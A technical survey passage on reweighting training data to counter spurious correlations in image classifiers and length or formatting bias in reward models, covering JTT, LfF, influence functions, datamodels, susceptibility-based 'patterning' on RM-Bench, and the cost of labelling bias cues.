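Here g is the gradient of the loss on x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If the sparrow labelled "waterbird" is left out of training, the loss on it rises sharply, because nothing else in the data suggests that sparrows are waterbirds. The gull in the forest has lower self-influence, because a fully trained network has learned something of what gulls look like from the other gulls. In line with this, ordinary self-influence was poor at finding off-diagonal samples. On most of the datasets that Jung and colleagues tried, less than a quarter of the samples it picked were off-diagonal.

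The proposed remedy is to measure self-influence after only five epochs, using a network trained with LfF's bias-amplifying loss. The network has learned little about gulls by then, so a gull in the forest contradicts almost everything it has learned. This makes off-diagonal samples much easier to tell from on-diagonal ones, but it does so by making them look mislabelled, so the confusion with label noise remains. Comparing early and late measurements could, in principle, separate off-diagonal samples from mislabelled ones. High self-influence at both times would suggest a wrong label, while high self-influence only early would suggest an off-diagonal sample.

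Jung and colleagues use each of three differently initialised networks to select the 100 highest-scoring samples per class, and keep the samples that all three select. They then fine-tune the biased model on this small set, mixed with samples from the rest of the data. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised an ordinary model's worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%. On the version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 without a correlation, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6%, a much smaller drop than LfF's.

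### Better first networks

Other researchers have tried to keep the first network biased for longer. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) found in *Echoes* that the first networks of both LfF and JTT end up fitting the off-diagonal training samples too. Stopping training very early doesn't fully solve this, because the network still misclassifies some on-diagonal samples, and there are so many of these that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. If 1% of the samples are off-diagonal and the network gets all of them wrong, along with 2% of the rest, only about a third of its mistakes are off-diagonal.

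After each epoch, the method lowers the weight of every sample that the first network gets wrong, so this network trains less and less on samples that contradict its bias. The second network uses the inverse weights. If each mistake halves a sample's weight, a sample that the first network has misclassified five times has a weight of 1/32 in the first network and 32 in the second. The method changes weights only in classes where the first network's error rate is already low, so that it doesn't reweight samples too early.

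In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) replace JTT's fixed number of copies with a graded weight. They draw each sample in proportion to the probability that a deliberately biased network disagrees with its label. A sample whose label gets a probability of 0.1 from that network comes up nine times as often as one whose label gets 0.9. This avoids a sharp cut-off between errors and correct answers, but mislabeled samples still get high weights because the network disagrees strongly with their labels.

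### Ranking, balancing, clustering and blurring

Methods from 2025 and 2026 use other traces of a bias. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the samples in each class by spuriosity, meaning how many of the bias cues a sample contains. A network trains on all samples at first. Once it gives a sample's correct label a high enough probability, the method ranks that sample and removes it from training. If most cows in the data stand on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night, the network first learns the backgrounds. Once the samples it can classify by background are gone, it learns the lighting, and only then the animals.

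This ranking suits datasets with several biases. On UrbanCars, the correct order starts with cars where both cues match, followed by those where only the stronger cue matches, then only the weaker one, then neither. The ranking agreed with this order with a Kendall correlation of 0.85 (1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.12 for the order in which an ordinary network learns the samples. Kappiyath and colleagues then train a network to give similar features to samples of the same class with different ranks. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 75.7% for Group DRO, which uses bias labels, and 33.3% for JTT. The ranking assumes that samples with fewer bias cues are harder to learn, so a mislabelled car would rank among the least spurious.

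Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, compute weights without an error set. They train a network on part of the data, typically half, because they found that smaller training sets make its features reflect the bias more strongly. They then choose weights within each class so that the weighted features of every class resemble those of the whole dataset:

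$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\|\mu_k(w)-\bar\mu\|^2 + d\big(C_k(w),\bar C\big)\right]$$

Here K is the number of classes, $\mu_k$ and $C_k$ are the weighted mean and covariance of the features in class k, $\bar\mu$ and $\bar C$ are those of the whole dataset, and d measures how far apart two covariances are. If the match were perfect, the features would carry no information about the class. Independence weighting has the same aim, but uses a table of bias labels instead of learned features. The weights in each class sum to 1, which balances the classes.

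Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. The method relies on the first network's features mostly describing the bias. If they also describe the bird, the weights will also hide part of the task cue.

Li and colleagues look at how the samples of a class cluster. In their simplified model, the task cue has strength 1, the bias cue has strength B, and the bias cue matches the label with probability ρ. They prove that off-diagonal samples lie closer to the average of the wrong class exactly when

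$$B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1$$

At ρ = 95%, a sample that goes against the correlation crosses over, landing closer to another class's average than to its own, once the bias cue is about 5% stronger than the task cue. Li and colleagues split each class into samples that cross over and samples that don't, then use the midpoint between the two parts' averages to estimate what the class would look like without the bias. They train a transformation that moves the features towards this midpoint and refit the classifier, which raised worst-group accuracy by about 20% on average over ERM. If the task cue is stronger, no sample crosses over in this idealised model, so the method finds no bias to remove, which is an advantage when colour is the task. Real data don't fit the model this closely, and a mislabelled sample would cross over too.

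All of these methods except Li and colleagues' try to use a network while it is still biased. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a fully trained network instead. It blurs every training picture and flags those whose predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies on-diagonal pictures by a shared rule that still works after blurring, but memorises off-diagonal pictures one by one, so blurring changes its predictions for them more easily.

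On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the pictures in each off-diagonal group (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged pictures, 36.6% were off-diagonal. Balancing the flagged and unflagged pictures within each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while balancing the true groups gave 85.8%.

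These results come from one dataset and one training run per method, and the starting point of 57.3% is low for Waterbirds. There may also be a simpler explanation than memorisation. The blur destroyed fine detail but preserved coarse structure and colour, so it may have erased much of the bird and left the lake. The network would then rely on the background, which changes its prediction mainly for off-diagonal pictures. If so, the method may fail for a bias cue that blurring also erases, such as a small watermark. Kumar didn't vary the amount of blur, so this explanation remains untested.

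These methods can only be compared safely within one paper. For LfF on Colored MNIST at 99.5%, the original paper reports 63.4%, Zhao and colleagues 52.5%, and Jung and colleagues 89.1%. Ordinary training also did far better in Jung and colleagues' version, with 71.8% compared with about 35% in the other two.

### The hidden need for bias labels

LfF and JTT don't use bias labels in training, but someone has to choose their settings. In JTT, these include the length of the first run and the number of copies. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a bias label for every validation picture. They also tried average accuracy, which requires no bias labels. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on test pictures, in percent, for each way of choosing.

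| | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LfF, Waterbirds | 44.1 | 78.0 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 62.5 | 86.7 |
| LfF, CelebA | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT, CelebA | 40.6 | 81.1 |

JTT's accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% when its settings were chosen with gender labels and half that, 40.6%, when they were chosen without them. Both figures come from the same paper and the same method, and only the rule for choosing settings differed. The lower figure is below the 47.2% that ordinary training reached in the main results, although the settings for ordinary training had also been chosen with gender labels.

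Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker regularization and longer training. These settings help a network memorise its training data, which makes its remaining mistakes less informative about the bias. Results are especially sensitive to the length of the first run. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when this run lasted 40 to 60 epochs, but worst-group accuracy was lower when it was shorter or longer.

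The labelled set can be small, and 119 pictures are enough for JTT on Waterbirds. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers still have to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups, which removes much of the reason for using a method meant to work without knowledge of the bias. This dependence is easy to overlook in later work. For instance, Kappiyath and colleagues call their comparison methods unsupervised but assume a small labelled validation set for tuning.

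Zhao and colleagues list whether each method uses bias labels in training and in validation. Their own method uses them in neither. They list ordinary training the same way, but their figures for it on Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, who tuned ordinary training with group labels.

A validation set can also help even without bias labels. The Waterbirds validation set is evenly split between backgrounds, so choosing a model by average accuracy favours models that ignore the background. Zhao and colleagues' 85.3% on CelebA is therefore better evidence than their 90.5% on Waterbirds that a method can work without bias labels.

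### What the user learns about the bias

LfF and JTT give the user a new model and a set of weights, but they do not identify the bias. It can also be hard to find by looking through the highly weighted pictures. JTT's error set for Waterbirds contains more waterbirds on water than waterbirds on land and landbirds on water combined. For CelebA, about three quarters of the error set consists of blond women, which suggests that the errors are related to blond hair rather than gender. Text descriptions of the errors can help identify the bias.

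*Sebra* gives somewhat more information, since its ranking puts samples with similar cues close together, but the user still has to work out what those samples have in common.

It's also hard to check whether the new model is free of a bias that the user hasn't identified. The user has to know which groups to compare to measure worst-group accuracy, and which cue to change to run a counterfactual test. On UrbanCars, for example, the length of JTT's first run determined which of the two biases it reduced and which it made worse, and a user without bias labels couldn't tell which.

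## Computing weights from a measured bias

Once a developer knows which bias a model has learned, the weights can target it directly. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a routine for this:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Test it on data without the training set's correlations, to find out which cue or combination of cues it relies on.
3. Give more weight to the training samples that contradict that cue or combination, and train again.

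In the made-up dataset of cats, dogs and humans, the weights depend heavily on the second step. The 60 pictures of a cat with a dog had a weight of 2.5 when the cue to correct was humans. If the test shows that the cat detector relies on dogs instead, independence weighting for the dog cue gives the same pictures a weight of 0.67. The largest weight, 2, then goes to the 20 pictures of a dog without a cat.

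One round may not be enough, because the retrained network can pick up a new bias. The developer then has to return to step 2. Another problem is that the diagnosis describes the old network, but the weights are used to train a new one. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out this mismatch in methods that infer groups from one network and then train another. Its own method infers the groups from an earlier stage of the same training run.

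### From a measured failure to a weight for each sample

The third step requires someone to identify which samples contradict the bias, but Mucsányi and colleagues note that many biases are subtle and hard to interpret. The developer can instead express the failure as a number F, such as the loss on the worst group in a small labelled set. The developer then estimates, for each training sample, how F would change if that sample were given slightly more weight.

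Suppose training has reached the minimum of the weighted loss. The samples' gradients $g_i$ then cancel out:

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i = 0$$

Raising one weight $w_i$ slightly upsets this balance, and the minimum moves by $-H^{-1}g_i$ per unit of added weight, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. If $g_F$ is the gradient of F, the failure changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\,g_F^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

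This is the influence function. A negative value means that giving the sample more weight reduces the failure. Jung and colleagues' self-influence is the same expression with the opposite sign and the sample's own loss as F.

For a large network, H is too big to invert, and it may have no inverse at all. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, avoid the problem by reweighting only for the last layer. They train a network on about 90% of the training set and freeze its features. Then they repeat three steps:

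1. Refit the last layer on the remaining 10%, using the current sample weights.
2. Compute each sample's influence on the loss of every group in a small set with group labels. Groups with higher losses count more, as in Group DRO.
3. Raise the weights of samples that reduce these losses and lower the others, but never below zero.

This automates the textbook's routine and repeats the diagnosis after every refit. A penalty on large parameters ensures that the loss has a single minimum and that the sample weights keep their effect. Worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, compared with 81.5% for DFR, which uses the same labels. The gain came from the two language datasets, while DFR did equally well on Waterbirds and better on CelebA. Leaving H out of the formula reduced the average to 79.4%.

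The weights also differed within groups, and the best models didn't give every group the same total weight. When Qiao and colleagues randomly changed up to 40% of the class labels among the samples to be weighted, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Nearly all the mislabelled minority samples got weights close to zero, whereas JTT would probably have duplicated many of them. This protection depends on correct labels in the small set that defines the failure. Qiao and colleagues had to choose the final model on separate data, because the weights could overfit the set that guided them.

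Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate the effect of leaving samples out. A datamodel predicts how confidently a network would classify a picture z after training on a subset D of the data:

$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i\in D}\tau_i(z)$$

The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ is the contribution of training sample i. Jain and colleagues estimate these coefficients from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. To score each training sample, they average its coefficients within each group of a labelled validation set, then across the groups, counting groups with higher losses more. Samples with a negative score get a weight of 0, and all others keep a weight of 1.

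They tested this on a CelebA task in which the label is young or old and the bias cue is gender. The training set had about 40,000 on-diagonal and 10,000 off-diagonal pictures, so subsampling to equal groups would discard 30,000. Using datamodels, they removed only about 10,000, and worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for subsampling.

Types of picture such as young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows scored lowest, and many of these pictures had wrong labels. Grouping the pictures only by age and gender would not have revealed these types. Removing all pictures of five such types raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%.

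### Length and formatting bias in reward models

Both methods start from groups defined by a known bias cue. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, start from a benchmark and use it to correct a reward model. A reward model learns its scores r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x, from pairs of responses in which one was chosen (y⁺) and the other rejected (y⁻). The loss on a pair is

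$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that y⁺ is better.

Length is a bias cue in such data. The longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite. Reward models trained on these data learn a strong bias from this mild correlation. Many of these models also favour lists, emojis and other formatting.

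*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. In one example, a reward model gave a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a further clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

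Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

- Easy: the correct response has the richer style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the richer style.

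Easy pairs are on-diagonal because style and correctness agree, while Hard pairs are off-diagonal because they conflict. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. In 2024, a leading reward model scored 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Susceptibility

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on 74,508 preference pairs. To measure how each pair affected the splits, they made many slightly altered copies of the trained model by continuing training with random noise. Some copies fit a particular pair better than others. If these copies also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving the pair more weight should lower that loss.

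The susceptibility turns this into a number. Let φ(w) be the loss on a split for the copy with parameters w, $\ell_j(w)$ its loss on training pair j, and L(w) its average training loss. Then

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\ \ell_j(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Subtracting L accounts for the weight that the other pairs lose when one pair gains weight. A negative susceptibility means that up-weighting the pair lowers the loss on the split.

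The covariance predicts the effect of reweighting because of how often each copy comes up. Among copies close to the trained model, the probability of a copy is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, where n is the number of pairs and β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. Moving a small share h of the training weight onto pair j changes L to $L + h(\ell_j - L)$, which multiplies each copy's probability by

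$$e^{-n\beta h(\ell_j(w)-L(w))}$$

To first order, the average of φ therefore shifts by $-n\beta h$ times the covariance, and dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility.

For a bowl-shaped loss, this covariance is proportional to the influence function. Using the covariance avoids inverting a matrix with nine billion rows. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies susceptibilities to a small language model to study which training data shape which parts of the model.

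### From susceptibilities to weights

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed using susceptibilities in reverse, by choosing a change in behaviour and then computing the sample weights that should produce it. In one experiment, small networks learned to classify bracket sequences. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checked for correct nesting, and the other checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Changing the proportions of sequences that were almost correct under one rule or the other changed how many networks learned each rule. So reweighting can sometimes affect which rule a network learns even when no training sample separates the two.

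For the reward model, the susceptibilities form a table χ with one row per split and one column per training pair. The target dμ lists the desired changes in the losses. The weight of pair j is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

where α sets the strength and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest set of weight changes that would produce the target, as long as the effects add up linearly.

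In a made-up example of the formula with four pairs and two splits, the target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer response chosen, only its length stands out | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B: shorter response chosen | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C: longer response chosen, with clearly better content | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
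| D: wrong label | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairs A and C look the same by word counts alone, but only A loses weight, because C also helps on Hard. D keeps its weight even though it harms both splits, because the target is only to change the difference between them.

The reason for raising the Easy loss is that part of the model's success on Easy comes from style, so a model that relies less on style should do worse there.

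At α = 3, pair A has a negative weight. When a weight is negative, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight without its minus sign. They call this a heuristic because the swap changes the gradient by more than the formula prescribes. If the model scores the originally chosen response 2 points higher, the reversed gradient is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as strong as it should be.

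### Results after retraining

Wang and colleagues tried several targets and strengths and settled on target changes of +2, −1 and −2 in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with α = 250. The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% were negative. Changes this large are well beyond the range where effects add up linearly, so the formula gives a direction, but the strength has to be found by trial and error.

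They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs. Training lasted only one pass through the data, which left little time for the weights' effect to fade. They also reused these weights to train reward models from three other language models. The table shows percent accuracy with equal weights and with the new weights, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models with its own prompts.

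| Starting model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 77.4 → 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 → 68.1 | 67.2 → 65.9 | 41.5 → 57.6 | 71.5 → 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 → 71.7 | 71.2 → 69.9 | 44.3 → 57.9 | 79.4 → 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 → 84.2 | 71.5 → 71.2 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 77.9 → 77.3 |

For Gemma 2 9B, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%) because the gain on Hard offset the loss on Easy. Accuracy on Normal, where style doesn't indicate which response is better, fell slightly, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content.

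The effect varied by subject. On general-knowledge prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, slightly above Easy accuracy, so the style bias was practically gone. On code prompts, Hard accuracy hardly changed (29.1% to 29.4%).

The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the one they came from. Reusing them saves a lot of computation, since computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on current graphics processors. On Llama, the weights improved the result on Hard by only 2.8 points, although the original Llama reward model had almost as large a gap between Easy and Hard and learned from the same pairs. So the same weights may not help much on another model, even one with a similar bias that was trained on the same dataset. Nobody computed weights from the Llama model itself, so it's unclear whether those would have done better. The training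 settings also differed between the models.

Reweighting is not the most effective remedy for this bias. The best reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 93.5% on Hard, but its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, while patterning adds none to the original 74,508. Patterning also doesn't beat every method that collects no new data. Wang and colleagues cite SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it. Its best reported gain on Hard was 13.2 points, on a different model.

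### Weights based on length alone

The weights tended to be lower when the chosen response was longer, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the difference in length accounts for about 5% of their variation. If it accounted for nearly all of it, the susceptibilities would add little, because the difference in length can be computed without training a model. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with bullet points, headings or other formatting, although RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length.

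Wang and colleagues made a second set of weights that depended only on the difference in word count, and trained a reward model with them. These are the results of single runs:

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| From susceptibilities | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| From length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length weights reversed the bias, so the model favoured short responses. Average accuracy over the three splits also fell to 61.7%, compared with 65.7% for the susceptibility weights, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5.

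The length weights were far more aggressive than the susceptibility weights, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. When the chosen response's length advantage is one standard deviation above average, the length formula gives the pair a weight of −1.5, while the susceptibility weights for such pairs average about 0.84. Wang and colleagues set the strength of the length weights by a rule, without tuning, but chose the susceptibility target after a search. They acknowledge that gentler length weights might work better, so the experiment rules out only one simple substitute for the model-based weights.

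### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The susceptibility weights had a serious side effect on the 157 RM-Bench safety prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%.

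Each weight belongs to one training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. A helpful answer is usually longer than a refusal, so they searched for pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was not. They found 3,466, with an average weight of 0.51. The average was only 0.27 for the 2,112 pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as the refusal. More than a quarter of these pairs had negative weights, so the retrained model learned from them that refusing was better.

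Length explains only part of these low weights. Other pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the drop seems to be specific to refusals. The target may be partly responsible, since it specified a higher loss on all Easy pairs, including those in which a long, helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, about the same as before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 didn't change. So less than 3% of the training pairs caused about 70% of the drop in Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts, and they did little or nothing to correct the style bias.

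### A separate target for each subject

A more detailed target also avoided most of the damage. Wang and colleagues replaced the three losses with fifteen, one for each combination of split and subject, with harmless and harmful safety prompts as separate subjects. For each subject, the target was a higher Easy loss, an equally large reduction in the Hard loss, and no change in the Normal loss.

Easy accuracy on the harmless safety prompts then fell by only 1.7 points. Across all subjects, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.6%. The weights no longer correlated noticeably with length.

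But the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. The more detailed target produced more extreme weights, and 18.1% of them were negative, which meant swapping the responses in about 13,500 pairs. That may have taught the model some wrong preferences.

The weights for two parts of the training data suggest both a strength and a weakness of the method. The method increased the weights of OffsetBias, a set of 8,304 pairs designed to counteract style bias, on average, though it had no information about the pairs' purpose. It reduced the weights of Magpie Ultra, a set of 22,624 pairs in which a capable model wrote the chosen response and a much cruder one wrote the rejected response. These pairs look sound, and the susceptibilities suggest that they generally help, but the method reduced their weights because they help more on Easy than on Hard.

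### One benchmark as target and test

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the bias and to measure how well they had corrected it. The susceptibilities that set the weights come from losses on the same prompts later used to measure the 14.2-point gain on Hard. The reward model never trained on those prompts, but the weights could still work better on them than on new prompts. Holding out part of RM-Bench for evaluation would have tested this. Qiao and colleagues took that precaution by choosing their final model on separate data.

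RewardBench 2 is independent of the target and the training pairs, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the target and the strength, so it isn't an untouched test either. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell with both targets, but it barely changed with a milder setting that gained 9.2 points on Hard. These figures suggest that a developer can reduce the bias with little loss of general accuracy. They aren't evidence that the reward model is less biased on other data, because RewardBench 2 doesn't separate style from correctness as RM-Bench does.

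A stronger test would measure the same bias on different data. *BiasReducer* evaluates on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, seven sets from another benchmark that cover cues such as length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and a set in which style conflicts with people's preferences.

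## What cue annotation costs and how far partial labels go

Most of the methods so far need labels for the bias cue, whether to compute weights, choose settings or check the result. For ordinary photographs, people would have to label every cue that might matter, and they rarely know in advance which cues those are.

### The number of combinations

Suppose each picture has a class label from a set $\mathcal{Y}$ and a value for each of M bias cues $A_1, \dots, A_M$. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the number of groups as

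$$K = |\mathcal{Y}| \cdot \prod_{m=1}^{M} |A_m|$$

where the bars stand for the number of possible values. With k yes-or-no cues, there are $2^k$ combinations for each label. Two labels and ten cues already make 2,048 groups.

Most of these groups are nearly empty. If each of k cues independently matches the label 95% of the time, a class needs $20^k$ pictures, on average, to include one where every cue mismatches the label. That is 400 pictures for two cues, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six.

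COCO's 80 object categories form 80 × 79/2 = 3,160 pairs, which is manageable. But a picture can contain any subset of the categories, and there are $2^{80}$ subsets, or about $10^{24}$. The 82,783 training pictures in COCO-Stuff can cover at most that many subsets.

### What the labels cost

Counting pairs is quick, but labelling takes a lot of people's time. The 2014 paper that introduced COCO reports more than 70,000 worker hours for about 328,000 pictures, or roughly 13 minutes per picture, including the time spent outlining objects. These labels still cover only a fixed list of objects.

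More careful labelling takes much more work. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 5,000 pictures in COCO's validation set. Over three rounds, workers marked every possible object of each class with a point. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The final set has 51,487 objects, so the last step alone took at least 566,000 judgments, or 113 per picture. At that rate, the 82,783 training pictures would need about 9.4 million judgments.

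Looking for bias cues class by class takes less work. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the procedure behind Salient ImageNet. For each category, the researchers looked at heatmaps for five random training pictures, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and judged whether each attribute belonged to the object, without using crowd workers. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this would mean looking at 5,000 pictures instead of 1.28 million.

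However, this produces only a list of suspected cues for each category, while reweighting requires a cue label for each picture. Five pictures can also miss a fairly common cue. A fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC carry a photographer's source tag, but five chosen at random would all lack it about a third of the time.

### How missing labels distort the weights

Even expensive labels can be incomplete. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled COCO's validation set, and their labels contain 40% more objects than the original 36,781. Some of the increase arises because they labelled each member of a crowd separately, whereas COCO may use a single label for a crowd of more than ten objects. But when experts reviewed 600 of the pictures, they found that 13.1% of the visible objects were missing from the original labels and 6.1% from the new ones. In a stricter count, limited to larger objects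 that annotators clearly agreed on, missing objects equalled 7.3% of the original total. Annotators had mostly overlooked small, partly hidden or densely packed objects.

Many of these gaps don't affect co-occurrence counts, which record only whether a picture contains a category. Missing one of five people changes nothing, but a picture whose only person is missed goes in the wrong cell of the table. Rare cells are distorted most because the misplaced pictures come from much larger cells.

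COCO-Stuff's ski pictures show how quickly this happens. Suppose that 2,180 of them really include a person and 29 don't, that people appear in half of all pictures, and that annotators miss the person in some share of the pictures that have one. Independence weighting then gives these results:

| People overlooked | Pictures labelled "skis, no person" | Weight of each | Share of ski pictures' total weight on the 29 real cases |
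|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 38 | 50% |
| 1% | 51 | 22 | 29% |
| 5% | 138 | 8.4 | 11% |
| 10% | 247 | 4.9 | 6% |

At 5%, nearly four fifths of the pictures in the rare cell show ordinary skiers, and most of the extra weight goes to them.

If annotators overlook skis equally often in pictures with and without people, both counts shrink in proportion and the weights stay the same. But the model is then trained to predict that the pictures with overlooked skis contain none.

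Software can't yet reliably find the gaps. Penquitt and colleagues report that current methods for detecting label errors work well on artificial errors but poorly on real ones.

### Spreading a few bias labels

Developers can also label a small set by hand and let a network label the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the bias cue from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. When the network is confident about an unlabelled picture, its prediction becomes a training label for the next steps. Finally, the network labels the whole training set, and Group DRO uses these labels as if they were real.

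A single confidence threshold would favour the common groups. On CelebA, such a threshold kept 45,897 non-blond women but only 712 blond men. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group, and every group then contributed between 501 and 716 images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The small labelled set is either the whole validation set or a random 5% of it (about 60 pictures for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA).

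| | Spread from 5% of validation labels | Spread from all validation labels | Group DRO with all training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 86.7 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| MultiNLI | 76.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.1 |

JTT, which uses bias labels only to choose its settings, reached 76.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA with the same 5%.

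These results are surprisingly good given how many of the spread labels are wrong. With 5% of the validation labels, the network predicted gender correctly for 92.7% of blond women but only 75.7% of blond men. If these rates hold for the whole training set, the group labelled "blond men" contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Men make up 39% of this group but only 6% of all blond people in the data, so Group DRO's extra weight still reaches many blond men.

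Sixty labels are more useful on Waterbirds than they would be elsewhere, because its validation set is evenly split between backgrounds. A random 60 validation images would include six or seven waterbirds on land on average, compared with fewer than one in a random 60 training images.

### Choosing which samples to label

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retrain the last layer without using bias labels in training. With only the classes balanced in the held-out data, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without balancing.

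To get closer to DFR, they developed a method called SELF, which compares the finished network with a version saved early in training. SELF picks the held-out samples on which the two disagree most, asks for the class labels of just those samples, and fine-tunes the last layer on them. As few as 20 labels can be enough. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| | Class-balanced ERM | Last layer, balanced classes | SELF | DFR (uses bias labels) |
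|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 67.2 | 73.7 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.4 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 69.2 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

The 20 labels record the class, not the bias cue. SELF works without bias labels because samples from the worst groups are more common among those on which the early and finished networks disagree. This can hold even when the early network is less biased than the finished one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls during training, and choosing samples by the finished network's errors gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%.

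SELF's choice of samples explains only part of its performance, because fine-tuning on randomly chosen samples reached 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments. SELF also needs some bias labels to choose its settings, although LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number is enough.

A simpler variant uses no bias labels, even for tuning. It trains on 95% of the data and retrains the last layer on the other 5% with balanced classes. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, the variant raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three of the datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI.

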